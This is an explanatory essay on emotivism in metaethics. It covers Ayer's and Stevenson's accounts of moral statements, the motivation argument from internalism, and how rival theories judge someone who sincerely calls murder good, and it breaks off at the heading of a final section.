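# Emotivism, moral motivation and whether approving of murder can be a mistake

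## What emotivism says about moral statements

Emotivism is the view that moral statements chiefly express the speaker's attitudes and invite others to share them. An attitude here is a state of being for or against something, such as approval, disapproval or desire, rather than a belief about how things are. The view belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are, not which ones to accept. It took shape between the two world wars. In *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards suggested that "good", in its ethical use, refers to nothing and serves only to show the speaker's attitude and perhaps to stir up the same attitude in others. In 1934 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reported a similar idea from his younger colleague Austin Duncan-Jones. A. J. Ayer gave the best-known statement of the view in 1936, and the American philosopher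 C. L. Stevenson gave the most detailed one.

Ayer's famous example in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) is the accusation "You acted wrongly in stealing that money." In his analysis, the accuser states one fact, that the other person stole the money. The word "wrongly" adds no further fact, but works like a tone of horror or special exclamation marks added to "You stole that money". The general claim "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact at all, so it is neither true nor false. He treats it as equivalent to "Stealing money!!", where the shape and thickness of the exclamation marks show, by convention, that the feeling expressed is a special sort of moral disapproval.

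Duncan-Jones's version, as Broad reported it, uses an example of praise, while Ayer's uses blame. On this version, calling a deed good amounts to saying something like "That's an act of self-sacrifice. Hurrah!" The first sentence is true or false, depending on whether the person gave something up. The second is a cheer, which people can decline to join but can't refute. Many ordinary words both make a factual claim and express a feeling. In *Emotivism*, a chapter in the Gifford Archives, Brand Blanshard, a critic of the theory, grants that emotivists have a reasonable account of "that is sheer thievery", in which the speaker states that somebody took what legally belonged to another and also expresses disapproval.

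### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Emotivism depends on the difference between expressing a feeling and reporting it. Broad (1946), in *Some of the Main Problems of Ethics*, gives the example of a man who loses his collar-stud. He may exclaim "Damn!", or he may say "I am annoyed at finding that I have lost my collar-stud." Either way, a bystander learns that he is annoyed. But the longer remark is a statement about his state of mind, so it is false if he is only pretending. "Damn!" states nothing, so it is insincere if he is pretending, and a bystander who answered "That's false" would have misunderstood it. Broad adds that an animal can express anger by snarling, though it cannot judge that it is angry and so cannot report it.

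People often report a feeling and express it at the same time, so the two are easy to confuse. Someone who says "I am bored" in a flat voice does both. Ayer points out that the same tone would express boredom even if the speaker were talking about something else, and so would a gesture without words. Perhaps every report of a feeling also expresses it, but the emotivist needs only the claim that people can express a feeling without reporting it.

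Subjectivism is the view that a moral statement reports an attitude held by the speaker or the speaker's group. On the individual version, "Tolerance is a virtue" is true if the speaker approves of tolerance and false otherwise, so anyone who replies "You don't approve of it" contradicts the speaker. On Ayer's account, the reply doesn't contradict the speaker, who made no claim about their own feelings, though it may embarrass them by accusing them of insincerity. The group version of subjectivism differs even more from Ayer's account. Broad compares it to saying "Jazz music is popular", which a person who loathes jazz can truthfully assert.

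Ayer has an argument against each version of subjectivism. It is not self-contradictory to say that some things people generally approve of are not good. Nor does a man contradict himself if he confesses that he sometimes approves of what is bad, though he would if "bad" just meant "disapproved of by me". An emotivist can naturally read the confession as reporting approval while expressing disapproval, so the man's words are consistent even though his attitudes conflict. The main complaint against subjectivism is that a person's feelings do not settle whether their moral judgement is valid. Ayer thinks he avoids it by holding that moral judgements are neither valid nor invalid, though this arguably gives up more than answering the complaint requires.

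He leaves one use of moral words out of the theory. A person describing a society's customs may say that a practice "is wrong" and mean that it offends the moral sense of the people there. This is an ordinary sociological statement, which can be true or false. The theory is about the use in which the speaker condemns the practice.

Emotivism therefore combines two denials with a positive claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* separates the denials. The first is about language and holds that a moral sentence does not state a proposition, which would be true or false. The second is about psychology and holds that the state of mind the sentence expresses is not a belief. A philosopher could accept one and reject the other, but emotivists typically accept both, which makes them non-cognitivists. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs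 that can be true or false. Neither denial implies that moral sentences are meaningless.

Emotivism's positive claim about the meaning of moral statements is that moral words are conventional devices for performing a certain kind of speech act, much as cheering and booing are. The act has a sincerity condition, which is that the speaker must have the corresponding attitude to perform it sincerely. Someone who says "Lying is wrong" but does not mind lying at all is therefore insincere, like a supporter who cheers for a team he hopes will lose. Emotivists hold that he has not said anything false, because he has not stated anything.

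### Stevenson's additions

Ayer had noticed that moral words also influence the hearer. "It is your duty to tell the truth" comes close to a command, "You ought to tell the truth" is milder, and "It is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion. Stevenson makes this influence, which Ayer treats in a paragraph, the centre of his theory in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He writes that the major use of ethical judgements is "not to indicate facts, but to create an influence". If I tell a man that he oughtn't to steal, I want him to disapprove of stealing. If he merely concedes that I and nearly everyone else disapprove of it, I will feel that I have failed to convince him. Stevenson compares the difference between the older theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

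His best example is a munition maker who declares that war is a good thing. If the man meant only that he approved of war, his audience would grant it at once and he would have no reason to get excited. If he meant that most people approved of it, he would have to back down on learning that they don't. In fact he might then insist all the harder, since there would be more minds to change. (Stevenson later called this sort of conflict "disagreement in attitude".)

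Tying a word's meaning to its influence is difficult because the influence varies from one occasion to the next. A man who tells a visiting neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be passing on news, hinting that the neighbour should leave, or fishing for sympathy, but the words mean the same each time. Stevenson therefore distinguishes what a speaker is trying to do with a word from its emotive meaning, which is the tendency it has acquired, through the history of its use, to arouse feelings in hearers and to be used by speakers who have those feelings. He imagines a Miss Jones, aged 59, who overhears somebody call her an "old maid". She will take offence even if the speaker intended no slight. "Elderly spinster" would have conveyed the same information with less risk of offence, since the two phrases differ only in emotive meaning.

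In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson developed this into a general theory of meaning as a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains the theory with his own comparison to coffee. Coffee has a steady power to stimulate, although its effect on a given morning depends on how tired the drinker is and on the state of his stomach. "Hooray" likewise has a steady power to express and arouse enthusiasm, although people sometimes shout it with hardly any. Descriptive meaning is also a disposition, but it connects a word with beliefs. Stevenson thought nearly all words had both emotive and descriptive meaning, and that either could change while the other stayed the same. People who grew less fond of certain features of democracy might keep using the word for the same system but with less praise, or they might keep the praise and use the word only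 for the features they still liked.

A person can recognise these features of language without being an emotivist. Satris (1987), in *Emotive meaning*, observes that W. D. Ross and R. B. Perry, both cognitivists, recognised many of them. The emotivist goes further and says that emotive meaning is what is distinctively moral in a moral statement.

Stevenson's most quoted model of a moral statement renders "This is good" as "I approve of this; do so as well". The first half carries the descriptive meaning, and the second stands in for the influence on the hearer. Stevenson knew the model was rough. The second half is an order, which appeals to the hearer's conscious effort, and nobody can come to approve of a thing just by trying. An order also suggests that the speaker wants to influence the hearer without being influenced in return, whereas Stevenson believed that influence in moral discussion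 often runs both ways. The first half has a worse fault, because it reports the speaker's approval. Taken literally, it would require a person who called something good to defend the remark with evidence that they approve of it, which is absurd. Stevenson came to regret giving the model such prominence. In his second pattern of analysis, "good" describes a thing as having the qualities that the speaker's standards pick out, and also has a laudatory emotive meaning. Under either pattern, the descriptive part of a moral statement can be true or false. Stevenson's version of the first denial is therefore weaker than Ayer's, since it covers only the emotive part.

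### The grounds for the view, and what came of it

Emotivism first arose from a problem about knowledge and meaning. G. E. Moore had argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that however we describe a thing in natural terms, say as pleasant or as what most people want, it remains an open question whether the thing is good. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", any competent speaker would see that pleasant things are good by definition. Moore concluded that goodness is a special, non-natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism* explains how Ayer accepted Moore's premise but rejected this conclusion. Ayer held that a statement which is not true or false by definition has factual meaning only if observation could in principle verify it. Natural descriptions pass this test, but "good" is not synonymous with any of them, and no observation can settle a clash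 between two people's moral intuitions. He concluded that "good" has no factual meaning. Since the word is plainly not gibberish, he took its meaning to be the expression and arousal of feeling. This also explains why Moore's question stays open, since the facts about a thing leave it up to us whether to approve of it. Mahon (2005), in *Emotivism and Internalism*, quotes J. O. Urmson's verdict that the theory began in "epistemological despair", but the reasons for that despair now seem weak. Two expressions can be synonymous without this being obvious; otherwise no philosophical analysis could be both correct and informative. And, as Ross objected in 1939, the verifiability requirement fails its own test, because it is neither true by definition nor open to observation. Emotivism may still be right, but it needs other support. Stevenson had already pointed to some in what he called the "magnetism"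 of goodness, its tendency to influence the conduct of whoever recognises it.

Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard kept the emotivist idea that a moral sentence expresses an attitude without reporting it. They set out to build on it a systematic theory of meaning, in which the states of mind that sentences express determine the meaning of every sentence containing a moral word, however complex.

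### The sincere endorser

The munition maker may be misinformed about war, or he may be promoting his business. The sincere endorser is a harder case. She knows all the non-moral facts, her attitudes are consistent with one another, and she says "Murder is good" and means it. She knows what the victims suffer and what happens to their families, and she makes no exception for her own friends. "Murder" has to be a plain description here, something like the deliberate killing of an innocent person for gain. If the word already contained "wrongful", as "thievery" contains disapproval, her wording would conflict with the approval she means to express.

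On Ayer's account, moral argument can only show an opponent that he has the facts wrong or is applying his own principles inconsistently. In this case the sincere endorser of murder makes neither mistake, so argument stops and there is "no sense in asking which of us is in the right". She has expressed approval of murder and invited us to share it, and she meets the sincerity condition. She has said nothing false, because the moral part of her remark doesn't state anything.

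Most people will want to object that expressing approval of murder is wrong, which can mean two things. The first is that doing so is wicked. This is a moral judgement about the speaker's act, and an emotivist can make it as heartily as anyone, by expressing disapproval of her and of what she said. Stevenson remarks that he would be willing to join in condemning the munition maker at another time, but that explaining how the man uses "good" is a different job. Ayer's theory also doesn't imply that approving of murder is permissible. "There is nothing wrong with approving of murder" is itself a moral statement, and it expresses a tolerance that few emotivists feel.

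The protest may also mean that she is in error, like a person who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Error and wickedness can occur separately. Someone who adds up a bill incorrectly has done nothing wicked, and an informer who betrays a friend's hiding place may have every fact right. "Mistaken" has other senses, but if it means believing something false, emotivism as Ayer states it gives him no way to say that the sincere endorser is mistaken, though he can still call her wicked.

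## The case for emotivism from the link between moral judgement and action

If a man agrees that he ought to visit his mother in hospital, we expect him to feel some motivation to go, which we wouldn't expect if he merely agreed that the hospital has six floors. Motivational internalism is the claim that anyone who judges an act right or wrong necessarily has at least a little motivation to act accordingly. Externalists deny this. The American philosopher William Frankena named the two positions in 1958, adapting terms that W. D. Falk had used in the 1940s. Emotivists can argue from internalism without relying on Ayer's views about verification. Copp, in *Morality in a Natural World*, calls the argument from internalism the most familiar one for non-cognitivism, though he thinks internalism is false.

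The argument began as an objection to Moore by G. C. Field, who was himself a cognitivist. Moore held that goodness is a simple quality which we perceive directly, and also that a thing's goodness is a reason for aiming at it. In a passage of *Moral Theory* (1921) that Mahon quotes, Field thought Moore could not consistently hold both views. Perceiving a quality can't by itself move us to act. When we pursue a good thing, our desire for it moves us, and nothing in Moore's theory connects that desire with the thing's goodness. Some people would happen to want things with this quality, as some happen to like a particular colour, while others could perceive it just as clearly and not care. Field took it as obvious that goodness is not like that.

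Stevenson, who cites Field in a footnote, turned the objection into one of three tests for a definition of "good". Goodness must have "a magnetism", so that a person who recognises a thing as good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favour. The other two tests are that people must be able to disagree sensibly about whether a thing is good, and that scientific method alone must not be able to settle the matter. Stevenson used the magnetism test against a definition he attributed to Hume, on which "good" means approved by most people. A man can see that most people approve of fox-hunting without becoming more inclined to favour it.

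Stevenson himself says that the magnetism test rules out only those definitions that leave out the speaker's own interest. Hobbes's definition, on which "good" means "desired by me", passes the test, since anyone who correctly judges that they desire a thing already has a tendency to pursue it. Yet this definition is subjectivist and therefore cognitivist, and Stevenson needed his other tests to exclude it.

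In 1945 Falk attacked H. A. Prichard, Ross and Broad for treating an obligation as a demand that exists outside the person who has it. When we try to convince a man that he ought to pay his bills, Falk wrote, we expect some change of heart if he accepts our argument, even if he still doesn't pay. We would find it odd if he replied that he now knew that he ought to pay, and why, but had no more incentive to do so than before. If an obligation were simply an external fact, his reply should be quite ordinary, like that of someone who has just learned the date of a battle and doesn't plan to do anything about it.

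J. O. Urmson offered another case in *The Emotive Theory of Ethics* (1968). A man who has lost the will to live can rationally say that a drink is poisonous but that he has no reason not to drink it, whereas he cannot rationally say that drinking it would be wrong but that he has no reason not to. Calling the drink poisonous therefore gives a reason only to someone with a certain desire, while calling it wrong seems to give one regardless. Mahon points out that "reason" in this example most naturally means a justification, whereas internalism is about motives, and a person can have one without the other. Someone in a deep depression may accept that there is an excellent reason to get out of bed and feel no inclination to do it. Field makes much the same mistake when he moves, within a few lines, from treating goodness as a reason to treating it as a motive. Falk's debtor is a better example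 for the emotivist because he says outright that he has no incentive.

### The argument and its premises

Hume supplied the basic reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, starts from a modern version by Russ Shafer-Landau and tidies it up. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Necessarily, anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act in accordance with it. (The internalist premise.)
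2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate anyone nor produce any state that does. (The Humean premise.)
3. So moral judgements are not just beliefs.

The word "just" leaves room for states of mind that are beliefs and desires at once, which some philosophers accept under the name "besires".

Hume supports the internalist premise by appealing to common experience. People's sense of duty often governs what they do, and the thought that an act is unjust often deters them from it. The claim that moral judgement necessarily motivates came later, in the work of philosophers such as Falk and Frankena, who were discussing what it is to judge that one ought to do something.

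Hume gave a more elaborate argument for the Humean premise. He thought that we use reasoning to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he must pay, and the total would not move him to act if he had no such purpose. Knowing that one thing causes another has no influence on a person who is indifferent to both. Beliefs can direct a desire towards its object, but the desire has to be there. The modern Humean theory of motivation generalises this into the claim that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Its opponents think that some beliefs can, and they often have moral beliefs in mind.

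Eggers points out that the argument's conclusion depends on whether this Humean premise is contingent or necessary. If it is only a generalisation about human psychology, the argument shows only that human moral judgements happen not to be just beliefs. There could still be creatures whose beliefs did move them and whose moral judgements were beliefs. Non-cognitivists usually intend their theory as an account of what moral judgements are and what moral words mean, so they need the Humean premise to hold necessarily too, which is much harder to establish by observing how people behave.

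The argument also needs a strong internalist premise. If the premise were only that people usually have some motivation to act on their moral judgements, a cognitivist could easily explain it. Most people want to do what is right, and this desire combines with their moral beliefs to motivate them. In the same way, the belief that the ice is thin keeps most people off a pond because they don't want to drown, and this doesn't show that "the ice is thin" expresses an attitude.

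Changing "usually" to "always" does not quite complete the argument. If "good" meant "desired by me" and people could never be wrong about their own desires, everyone who judged a thing good would have a motive to pursue it. But the judgement would still be a belief, and the motive would come entirely from the desire it reported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitivism similarly says that defenders of theories that relativise moral truth to the speaker can accept quite a strong internalism and remain cognitivists. The emotivist has to show that the moral judgement itself supplies the motive, without help from any desire that exists independently of it.

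Eggers argues that once the premise has this form, it can be weaker in another respect than most philosophers suppose. If beliefs can never motivate by themselves, the argument only needs moral judgements to always be able to, even if exhaustion or depression sometimes stops them. He also allows judgements to motivate different kinds of action. The judgement that Nero was wrong to kill his mother can't move anybody today to spare her, but it may move them to protest when other people behave in the same way.

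This makes the argument less vulnerable to the amoralist, a person who makes sincere moral judgements but is not moved by them. It also gives up some evidence. If everyone who made a moral judgement had a matching motive, whatever else they wanted, we would have good grounds for thinking that the judgement supplied it. If some people make the judgement but lack the motive, an externalist can say that they lack the usual desire to do what is right. Eggers's non-cognitivist has to say that something stopped the judgement from having its effect, and we may be unable to tell from the outside which explanation is correct.

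### What the comparison with cheering explains

Emotivists have a simple explanation of the link between moral judgement and motive. A supporter who cheers sincerely is in favour of her team, so she will have some tendency to help it, for example by buying tickets. We don't need to add a further desire to explain this. In the same way, a person who sincerely says "Stealing is wrong" must disapprove of stealing, and disapproving of something partly consists in being inclined to avoid it and hinder it. The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stevenson reports that in *Ethics and Language* he treated an attitude as a disposition to assist or hinder its object. On that definition, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement has such an attitude, and therefore has some motive to act accordingly.

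The explanation also applies to someone who sincerely endorses murder. If she means what she says, she must have some tendency to commit murders, help others commit them, or at least not stand in their way. If she showed no sign of this and was as careful of her neighbours' lives as everyone else, an emotivist would begin to doubt that she approved of murder at all.

However, the comparison is with something people do aloud, and people keep many of their moral judgements to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitivism illustrates the problem with apologies. Saying "I'm sorry" is a conventional way of expressing regret, but someone can apologise without feeling any, and we would not then say that she *was* sorry. Explaining what apologies are therefore does little to explain what it is to be sorry, and explaining moral speech might do equally little to explain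 silent moral judgement. To explain why people act on judgements they never voice, the emotivist must add that making the judgement consists in having the attitude.

Emotivism explains the link between moral judgement and action, and this seems to count in its favour to the extent that the link exists. The stronger claim, that only a non-cognitivist can explain the link, is harder to support, because the explanation from cheering relies only on the idea that moral statements express attitudes. It doesn't require denying that they are true or false. A cognitivist could therefore adopt the explanation and keep moral truth, a point the same entry credits to Copp.

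Copp (2001), in *Realist-Expressivism*, uses an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. A person who calls a dog a "cur" says something true or false about the dog and also expresses contempt for it. Copp thinks moral words have a similar colouring. Someone who calls an act wrong ascribes a property to it and, by the word's conventions, conveys that she subscribes to a standard that forbids it. He compares this to Stevenson's example of "old maid", which conveys disrespect in the same way. Any listener would find it strange if a speaker called an act wrong and then showed no objection to it, but this would not imply that she had failed to state anything.

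Copp's theory does not explain everything the emotivist wanted to explain. Copp observes that using the word "cur" expresses contempt, but that it doesn't follow that a person must feel contempt to have the belief she states with it. By the same reasoning, she could believe that an act was wrong without any attitude against it. Copp accepts this result because he rejects internalism. His theory connects attitudes with moral speech, whereas an emotivist also connects them with moral thought. The ambitious claim therefore needs both the Humean premise and a necessary link between motivation and silent judgement, and the fact that some remarks sound odd does not establish that link.

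Other philosophers doubt that the attitude is part of the meaning of moral words even in speech. Stephen Finlay's *Value and Implicature* (2005) argues that hearers more plausibly infer the attitude from the conversation, which would make it like the hint to leave that a neighbour takes from "I am loaded down with work." A speaker can easily cancel that hint by adding "but do stay". An emotivist may reply that "Torture is wrong, but I have nothing against it" sounds much worse. It does, though other examples are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitivism mentions Woods's (2015) objection that people can often call something good or right while denying that they approve of it, without seeming incoherent.

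### Missionaries and cannibals

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who treated moral judgements as a kind of prescription, found evidence in the way we translate that these judgements are linked to action. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals whose most general word of praise happens to sound like the English "good". The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect many scalps. They disagree about almost everyone but still understand each other well enough. The cannibals realise that the missionary is commending the meek, which they find odd.

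We translate the cannibals' word as "good" because they use it to guide their choices. If it simply described the people they apply it to, we should translate it as something like "brave and rich in scalps". The missionary and the cannibals would then be using one sound for two unrelated ideas, and they would have nothing to argue about. Similarly, we take the sincere endorser to be calling murder good, rather than misusing English, because she uses the word to recommend what she applies it to.

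Hare's example is more persuasive about communities than about individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cognitivism, it supports the conclusion that accepting a moral judgement must *normally* incline the members of a society to act on it. One jaded cannibal could use the word correctly and feel no such inclination, so long as most of his neighbours did. Elsewhere in the book Hare requires more: a person who sincerely assents to a command addressed to himself will carry it out if the occasion has come and he is able to. The translation example does not support this stronger claim. A cognitivist who denies the strict link between judgement and motive can accept the looser one without much trouble.

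### Who actually used the argument

Mahon shows that the argument from motivation did not lead the emotivists to their view, though philosophers often assume it did because it now seems the natural argument for an emotivist to give. Ogden and Richards wrote about the attitude a speaker expresses and the effect on the hearer, but did not mention the speaker's own motivation to act. Ayer remarked that moral words can stimulate action, but he was discussing their effect on other people. Urmson thought the argument was a good one, but could find nothing like it in print before Stevenson's 1937 paper. In 2001, Robert Martin defended Ayer by supplying the argument on his behalf.

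Ayer might not have wanted it. In a 1984 essay he returned to his earlier claim that a man who confesses to approving of what is wrong does not contradict himself. He was now inclined to think that the man does, provided that he is using "wrong" to evaluate and that his approval is moral. But Ayer hesitated because of Milton's Satan, who declares "Evil be Thou my good". He was not convinced that this was incoherent. Satan might have a policy of violating principles that he himself acknowledges, and diabolism would be much tamer if he were only breaking a code that he didn't share.

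Mahon concludes that Ayer refused to endorse internalism. Ayer never endorsed it, but Satan is a doubtful counterexample to it. Internalism requires only that someone who judges an act evil has *some* motivation against doing it. Satan may well have such a motivation, along with a stronger desire to do the act because it is evil. His rebellion would arguably lose its point if he had no motivation to follow the principles he violates. Ayer's hesitation is therefore weaker evidence against internalism than Mahon suggests.

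Internalism might also have seemed useful to Ayer in defending his claim that moral words express a special, moral sort of disapproval. Alexander Miller objected in 1998 that no observable behaviour could show that someone's disapproval was of this sort, which would make the distinction meaningless by Ayer's own standards. Mahon suggests that an internalist could reply that we recognise moral attitudes by the fact that they always motivate. This reply is not very convincing, since a strong dislike of spiders motivates people just as reliably.

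The evidence on Stevenson is more mixed. His 1935 doctoral dissertation defends emotivism without mentioning magnetism. The idea appears in his 1937 paper, which cites Field in a footnote, but Mahon finds neither the magnetism argument nor any reference to Field in *Ethics and Language* (1944). Mahon infers that internalism was never very important to Stevenson.

*Ethics and Language* does contain a related example, though. Suppose we have been urging a man to admit that he acted wrongly. He answers that he entirely agrees, and that this makes him keener to do the same again. Stevenson thinks we would be puzzled at first and would then look for another meaning in the remark. Perhaps the man is mocking conventional morality and really means that the act was all right. We would hardly accept that he agrees with us, because we were trying to make him disapprove of his act and he plainly doesn't.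 The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stevenson calls this his "Internalist Argument" and lists it among four arguments for the view that moral disagreement is essentially a conflict of attitudes. The current version says only that Stevenson seems to appeal to internalism, and adds that his main project was to work out a non-cognitivist theory in detail, more than to prove it superior to its rivals.

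Mahon discusses the same passage and accepts it as evidence that Stevenson was an internalist. But he denies that it amounts to an internalist argument, since Stevenson claims only that the man must share our disfavour, not that disfavour must motivate. This objection seems too strict. If an attitude is a disposition to assist or hinder its object, the link to motivation is already part of the definition, and Frankena's account of internalism allowed the motivation to be dispositional. Mahon is right that neither Ayer nor Stevenson came to emotivism by this route, but Stevenson appears to have kept the idea after he dropped the word "magnetism". Frankena described internalists as holding that motivation is "built into" moral judgement, and acknowledged in a note that he owed this use of the phrase to his colleague Stevenson.

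## Rival accounts of moral judgement, motivation and error

Anyone who accepts both premises of the motivation argument has to accept that moral judgements are not just beliefs. A philosopher who finds that implausible can reject a premise instead. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith organised *The Moral Problem* (1994) around this choice. The book sets out three claims that all seem plausible but don't seem to fit together. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them along these lines:

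1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do a thing is motivated to do it, other things being equal.
3. Motivation takes both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and these are separate states of mind.

Many philosophers accept the last of these, the Humean theory, because of a difference between belief and desire that Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in 1957. Faraci and McPherson (2016) retell her story in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*. A shopper carries a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him and lists what he puts in his trolley. If butter is on both lists but not in the trolley, the shopper should fetch some, whereas the detective should cross it off. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they ought to fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's because we try to make the world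 fit them. If moral judgements are like the detective's list, it is puzzling that they move anyone to act.

Smith sorts philosophers by the claim they give up. Non-cognitivists such as Ayer deny that moral judgements are beliefs, externalists such as Philippa Foot deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and anti-Humeans such as John McDowell deny that motivation needs a separate desire. Smith also thinks the need to give up one of these claims explains why people hold these views. This is doubtful in Ayer's case, given Mahon's evidence that Ayer never used the argument from motivation.

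These positions also differ in what they imply about someone who sincerely says "Murder is good." Most of them are theories of right and wrong, so suppose she also thinks it is right to commit murder.

### Externalist realism

Realists hold that some moral judgements are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on who is judging. Brink (1989), in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, argues that we all start out as realists without noticing it. We assume that moral claims can be true or false, that some people are more perceptive about them than others, and that moral opinion has improved on matters such as slavery. Brink thinks only a serious objection should make us give up realism, and he doesn't count the motivation argument as one because he denies that moral judgements must motivate. Externalists, who share this denial, often cite the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements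 but isn't moved by them. The evidence that such people exist is disputed.

Externalists agree that moral judgements usually motivate, and they explain this by desires that most people happen to have. Svavarsdóttir proposes a desire to be moral. In a reply to her critics (2001), she says that even a fully rational person deliberating correctly could make a moral judgement and not be moved by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes other proposals. Brink suggests that if sympathy is as deep and common as Hume believed, moral motivation will be widespread and predictable without being necessary. Peter Railton points to people's wish to be able to justify their conduct from an impartial standpoint.

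For an externalist realist, the sincere endorser has a false belief. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) explains what makes it false. In his example, snow brings down a roof and a builder explains that the rafters ought to have been thicker, which states a fact about what such a roof needs to stay up. Railton thinks that moral "oughts" also state facts, but about what is rational from a social point of view. An act is right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. Killing an innocent person for gain would surely fail this test. Brink's standard is similar. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains that he takes moral facts to be facts about human flourishing, which the social sciences can study. Unlike Ayer, Brink (1984) holds in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from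 disagreement and queerness* that people can in principle resolve any genuine moral dispute through argument, by working out which beliefs cohere best.

This verdict is open to doubt. The sincere endorser knows what murder does to everyone's interests, so she presumably knows that murder fails Railton's test. But she doesn't accept that failing the test makes an act wrong. Railton could treat this as ignorance of a further fact, like knowing that a glass contains H2O but not that it contains water. She could answer that she never used "right" to mean whatever passes his test. Even if she admitted her mistake, she might have no motive to act differently. Railton acknowledges in a note that what is rational from a social point of view may not be rational for a particular individual.

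### Smith's objection to externalism

Smith's objection is about people who change their minds. Suppose a woman has always voted for a libertarian party, and a friend convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now be motivated to vote for them. An internalist would expect this. An externalist has to find a desire that explains it, and her old desire to vote libertarian cannot explain it. The natural candidate is a desire to do what is right.

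Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, shows that "wanting to do what is right" is ambiguous in the same way as "I want a sloop". The speaker may want one particular boat or any sloop at all. A person who wants to do what is right may want particular things that are in fact right, such as helping her friends, or she may want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Only the second desire explains why the voter's motives follow her judgement.

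But Smith thinks that good people care directly about justice, or about the people they love, and are not moved by this desire. He imagines a man who saves his wife rather than a stranger, but only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right. Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care directly about nothing except doing what one believes to be right.

Lillehammer replies that a good person sometimes needs this desire. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets somebody charming at a party and is tempted to have an affair. At that moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she still judges that the affair would be wrong, and she goes home because she wants to do what is right. In another of his examples, a father discovers that his son is a murderer, and knows that the boy will go to the gas chamber if he tells the police. He judges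 that he ought to tell them, and does. We would hardly think better of him if he had a direct desire to send his son to his death.

The reply seems right. The man who saves his wife looks bad because his only tie to her is duty, and externalists needn't describe good people like that. Wallace (2001), who criticises other parts of Svavarsdóttir's view, agrees with her that externalists can allow for direct concern about honesty, fairness and other people's welfare. The desire to be moral can exist alongside these concerns, and can guide a person when the concerns fail or when she revises her moral opinions. Smith's objection would succeed only if externalists had to make this desire a good person's sole basic moral motive.

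### Rationalism

Smith's own solution keeps all three claims. On his view, to believe that an act is right is to believe that we would all want people to do it if we were fully rational. This is a belief about an objective matter, since its truth doesn't depend on what the speaker wants. If someone thinks she would want to give to famine relief if she were fully rational, but has no desire at all to give, she is irrational, because her desires don't match her belief. The judgement therefore motivates her in so far as she is rational. This is consistent with the Humean theory, because the desire is still separate from the belief, and a weak-willed person may have the belief without the desire.

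Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, likewise holds that moral judgements motivate people insofar as they are rational. Wallace traces this view to her interest in reasons for action, since a rational agent will respond to moral considerations if they are reasons. He thinks this sets too high a standard for rationality. If a person has a good reason to save for retirement but does not accept that she does, she is imprudent if she fails to save. She would be irrational only if she accepted that she had a reason and still felt no inclination to save.

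Under Wallace's distinction, the sincere endorser needn't be irrational in this narrow sense, but rationalists think that she has a false belief about reasons. On Smith's analysis, her judgement implies that all fully rational people would want people to commit murder, and they would not. She can be mistaken even if her attitudes are consistent, because a consistent set of desires can still differ from the set that fully rational people would share. Externalists struggle to explain why the mistake should matter to her, but rationalists can say that she is wrong about what she herself has reason to do.

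Lillehammer points out that if it is irrational not to be motivated by one's moral judgements, this applies to terrible judgements as well as good ones. Someone who sincerely endorsed murder but felt no inclination to kill anybody would then be irrational for lacking that inclination. Smith can soften this awkward consequence, because on his view reason requires only that her belief and her desires match, and she could achieve that by giving up the belief.

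The larger difficulty is whether fully rational people would agree. Smith was optimistic in 1994, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he concedes that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and revise their own views until those views are as coherent as possible. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon bases morality on a kind of contract. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them began from credible premises, and we had hoped to learn what is desirable from their agreement.

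Smith now argues from the nature of agents. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success; a good parasite, for example, is one that lives off its host well. An agent acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them, and an ideal agent would very reliably do what it had most reason to do. But other agents, or its own earlier choices, may get in its way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. All of us therefore have reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever else we want, and an act is wrong when there is a decisive reason of this kind against it. Murder destroys all the victim's abilities. By this standard, someone who sincerely endorses murder has a false belief, and her lack of any desire not to interfere is a further fault.

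The argument moves from what makes an agent secure to what she should want for others, and this step is doubtful. Other people's restraint protects the endorser, but it is less clear that her own restraint does. If she were powerful enough, she might do very well by dominating everyone else. Smith answers that her success would be fragile, since she would lose it in any similar situation where she was not the stronger party. She might agree that this makes her a less than ideal agent and ask why she should mind.

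### Beliefs that motivate by themselves

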